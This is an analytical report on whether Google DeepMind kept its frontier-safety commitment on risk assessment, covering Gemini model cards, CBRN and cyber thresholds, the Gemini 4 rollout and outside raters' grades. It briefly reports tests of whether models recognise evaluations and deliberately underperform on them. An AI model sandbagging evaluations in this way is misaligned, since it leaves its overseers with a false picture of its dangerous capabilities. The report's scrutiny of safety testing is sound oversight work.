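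Google's results for CBRN risks are harder to follow over time. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer, was the first to reach the CBRN alert threshold. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025. At first the company could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. Gemini 3 Pro came out three months after Deep Think and did not reach the alert threshold, even though it scored higher on a biology benchmark. Google had changed its method to put more weight on real-world harm and less on capability alone. The new method may be better, but because of the change, the missing alert is not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than Deep Think.

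Google did not immediately make full safety reports routine. It released *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February 2026, and the model again reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical capability level (CCL). In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

In August 2026 Google stated in the model card for a smaller model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), whether the model had reached each CCL and TCL, and wrote that the full report would follow "shortly". Google had followed the same order with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this time readers could at least learn from the card which thresholds the model had crossed. Some of the experts who tried to misuse the model obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both CBRN scenarios that Google tested. Google judged the model below the CCL because average scores were modest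 and the experts had to steer it to get certain details.

### Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September and said it would roll out soon. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that it went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google withheld it from everyone else to keep it from hackers, and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access. Kavukcuoglu opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in a general release on 13 October. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

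This is close to what commitment I describes. Google decided who got the model first based on its view of the cyber risk, and its home government had access before the public did. It is less clear whether the government had access before the cybersecurity partners, since Google announced both at once. The safety material also came about two weeks after those partners got the model. The delay matters less than it did in March 2025, because a small vetted group poses far less risk than hundreds of millions of users.

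Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on independent testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks. The company also examined whether the model could recognise CBRN tests and deliberately underperform on them. A model that hides its abilities during testing could pass a pre-release assessment and then show them in use. Google had already found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a test environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there.

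Google made its newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, generally available on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), only four weeks after Argon. When releases come this close together, it matters a great deal how far Google relies on one model's results to clear the next.

### Assessment before and during training

Google has disclosed much less about these stages than about its tests of nearly finished models.

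The best evidence that Google assessed risks before training is its prediction based on Gemini 2.0. Google has not said when it made that prediction, so it could have been before training, during training or just before release. The method stops working once a model crosses an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the one for cyber attacks, so by Google's reasoning, that model's results could not show that the next generation would stay below the cyber CCL. Google needed another way to judge Gemini 3's cyber risk before training it, and the safety report does not describe one.

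The report does describe threat modelling, which a company can do before it has a model. Google's staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years. They worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step and how much AI could reduce it. This helps the company decide what to test for and how to interpret the results, but it does not forecast what a given training run will produce.

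There is more evidence of testing during development. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported running evaluations "continuously throughout and after the model's training". The published results cover content violations, the tone of refusals and instruction following, so they reveal little about severe risks. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that it had tested multiple versions during development for hacking, manipulation, AI research ability and knowledge of biology. Those tests do address severe risks, so Google's account is good evidence that it did not test only the finished model.

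But "during development" does not necessarily mean "during training". Google gives the completion of pre-training, the long main phase of training, as one example of what triggers its capability tests. A company that waited until then would find a dangerous ability too late to change the pre-training run. Google may also test checkpoints partway through, but it has not said that it did so for Gemini 3 Pro. The commitment calls for assessment during training only "as appropriate", so this missing information does not establish a breach.

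## How outside raters graded the company

Three nonprofits have graded Google on promises or practices that overlap with commitment I. The Midas Project (2025) graded all sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Tracker, a report card published on the day of the Paris deadline. SaferAI, a research group that specialises in risk management, scored the text of twelve company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades companies on a much wider range of safety practices.

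| Rater | What it graded | Method | Google's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Whether signatories published the promised framework, and its quality | A verdict and a letter grade | No higher than B- |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025, revised March 2026 | Framework text only | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% | 20% (median 18%) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Conduct, policies and public positions | Seven experts, 37 indicators, letter grades | C overall, C+ for Risk Assessment |

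### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project judged whether each company had met the promise fully, partly or not at all. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists six companies as having met it fully, four partly, and six as having fallen short. The letter grades measured quality. Anthropic got the highest, a B-, and six companies got an F.

The Midas Project's announcement does not give Google's verdict or letter grade. Google had a framework in force at the deadline, so it was probably one of the six companies that fully met the promise. The announcement lists Google among the companies whose policies specifically address serious risks, such as biological weapons and deceptive behaviour by models. Google's grade, the reasons for it, and whether the tracker scored commitment I separately remain unconfirmed.

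Even a confirmed "fulfilled" rating would be little evidence of whether Google DeepMind kept commitment I. The Midas Project described the Seoul promise as one to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies, meaning policies that define how much risk is too much and how the company will check for it. Such policies are mostly the subject of commitments II to IV.

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said the letter grades reflected the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. But the most relevant evidence about Google did not exist yet, because the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro six weeks after the deadline. Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take". He planned to keep updating the tracker, so the February grades may not be the latest.

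### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues graded only companies' written frameworks, not their model cards or research papers, because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a company might do something once and never repeat it. Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro therefore did not count towards its score. The scores are for version 3.0 of Google's framework, because version 3.1 came out the month after the revised study. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so Google's current score may be different.

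A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the practice, 25% if the account is partial and 100% if it is exemplary. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four groups that count equally. Google scored 22% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 27% for treating them and 11% for governance, for an average of 20%.

Google's score of 20% put it fifth of the twelve companies. Anthropic came first with 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%, because SaferAI took its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. Google's 20% is therefore low, but not as low as the same mark would be on a typical school exam.

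Much of the score has little to do with commitment I. It covers things like security against theft, internal audit and whether the company has a senior risk officer. Some criteria are much closer:

- **Choosing which risks to assess.** Google scored 43%, second only to OpenAI. It was the only company to cover all four areas that SaferAI looked for: cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and machine learning R&D.
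- **Looking for unknown risks.** No company scored above 10%. Like the others, Google had no stated process for finding kinds of danger that were not already on its list.
- **Showing that safeguards work.** Google scored 25% for describing an internal process to evaluate its safeguards against misuse. No company did better, and none showed that its safeguards were strong enough.
- **Protecting outside evaluators.** All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what external evaluators found.

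On testing frequency, Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Google had almost the same rule in version 1.0 of its framework, but only as an aim, and later dropped it. If Google had kept the rule and made it a promise, it could probably have had one of the best scores in the industry on this criterion.

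Anthropic and Naver have both committed to a testing schedule. Their rules may turn out to be badly chosen, but they weaken one defence of vague wording, that nobody yet knows enough to set firmer rules.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. One of the index's six domains, Risk Assessment, is the closest thing to an outside grade on commitment I, because the institute asks reviewers to grade "implemented assessments, not stated commitments".

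Google got a C+ for Risk Assessment in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Anthropic and OpenAI also got a C+ in 2026, and no company did better. On the institute's scale, a C means partial assessments with "little external input", and a B means robust assessments with limited external review.

The reviewers rated Google's model cards as slightly less detailed than those of the other two leaders, but far more detailed than those of the rest of the industry. They also criticised Google for having "no formal audit" of its safety tests, and every company for not running a human uplift trial on its current flagship model. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. An outside laboratory had included Gemini 2.5 Pro in a trial on biological threats, but Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the flagship that the panel graded, did not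 mention any uplift trial.

These grades do not establish what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) finished scoring in early July 2025. Google did not admit until late August that AISI got the model only after release, so the panel could not have known this. The 2026 panel graded a different model and considered evidence only up to 3 June, so its grade does not cover Gemini 4 either.

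#### What Google told the institute

For commitment I, Google's answers to the institute's survey are more useful than the grade. Google said it had commissioned outside testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro before public release, covering CBRN, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the testers. This is much clearer than anything Google has said about Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it is accurate, Google had outside results before it released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

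The answers also show how limited the testing was. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. Google turned off the filters relevant to each tester's field but did not provide a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI and Meta both provided one. If a model keeps refusing, a tester may underestimate what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

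Google paid the testers, though it said that payment never depended on their conclusions and that it checked their independence first. Google wrote its own summary of their findings and made the final decision on what appeared in the model card. None of this breaks commitment I, but readers cannot compare Google's summary with what the testers wrote.

In one answer, Google said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card did not mention them. It added that it considered Gemini 3 Pro the last "new" flagship under its framework. The framework's firmest rule about testing before release applies to new frontier models, so Google has a lot of discretion over when that rule applies. A company that wanted to skip a full assessment could start by calling its next model an update. Google did not skip testing this way with Gemini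 3.1 Pro, for which it reported results in every area the framework covers.

The survey gives much less information about internal use. The institute lists the timing of Google's external tests, relative to broad use inside the company, as "Not specified". OpenAI said its outside tests finished after broad internal use had begun, and Meta said its tests finished before. Google's silence matters if commitment I covers internal deployment. The index also has no indicator for whether a company assessed risks before or during training, so it can't show whether Google kept those parts of the promise.

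#### The overall grade

Google's overall C is a poor guide to whether it kept commitment I, because the institute averages all six domains, which include privacy, military use and whistleblowing. Raising Google's Risk Assessment grade from a C+ to an A would have increased its overall score only from 2.01 to about 2.3 out of 4.3.

The index's indicator for the Seoul commitments covers only whether a company signed them and how far it has got with its framework. A different finding attracted press attention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) mainly reported that leading companies, including Google DeepMind, had weakened key safety commitments, among them their pledges to pause development. That is a serious criticism, but it concerns what a company does after it finds a danger, which commitment IV covers, rather than how it assesses risk.

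### Why "fulfilled" and 20% can both be right

Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% in a study of twelve companies, which they chose because each had fulfilled the Seoul promise to publish a framework. The median score was 18%. A short, vague document was enough to fulfil that promise, but the score depended on how much the document committed the company to do.

Google's C+ is compatible with both results because the grade depends mostly on what Google did. Google's framework leaves a lot to the company's discretion, but the tests Google published for the Gemini 3 models go well beyond the framework's minimum requirements.

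The same difference explains a disagreement about Meta. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google, whereas AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their narrow focus on written commitments, since Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling threats and Google's used more optional wording. That explanation seems right to me, though SaferAI's one-point gap is small.

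### Objections to the grades

All three ratings involve a lot of judgement. Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between a score of 25% and one of 50% is not always sharp. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising three of them from 25% to 50% would add more than a point to Google's total, enough to close the gap with Meta. The researchers reasonably reply that they published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to check because its reviewers choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential.

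The raters' evidence can also be wrong. The institute's grading sheet listed Google's implementation of its framework as "in progress", although Google had answered "fully implemented". This probably made little difference to the grades discussed here, because the reviewers also received the survey answers and the item was not part of Risk Assessment. Google's own answers need checking too. When asked about changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, Google chose the option stating that it had described them all in the model's documentation, but then explained that they were not in the model card.

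Another objection is that the raters have their own aims. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute both want companies to be more cautious, and one of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its study, and based its criteria on its own earlier proposal for how AI companies should manage risk. SaferAI disclosed its work for G42, and the institute leaves the grading to outside experts it selected for having no conflicts of interest. These aims and ties are reasons to read the raters' explanations rather than rely on the ranks, but they don't show that any particular criticism of Google is mistaken.

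The agreement between raters is also weaker evidence than two independent low marks for the same framework would be. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of SaferAI's underlying evidence to grade its Safety Frameworks domain, where Google got a C.

For commitment I, the most important objection is that raters depend on what companies disclose. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little may get a worse grade than one that tests less but describes its tests well. SaferAI replies that companies should make these commitments public because outsiders can't otherwise hold them to account. That argument justifies marking a company down for secrecy, but not concluding that it skipped the tests.

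Independent audits would help. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's requirements for their safety frameworks. The auditor will see unredacted material that no rater has had. But a developer with a weaker framework will face a less demanding audit.
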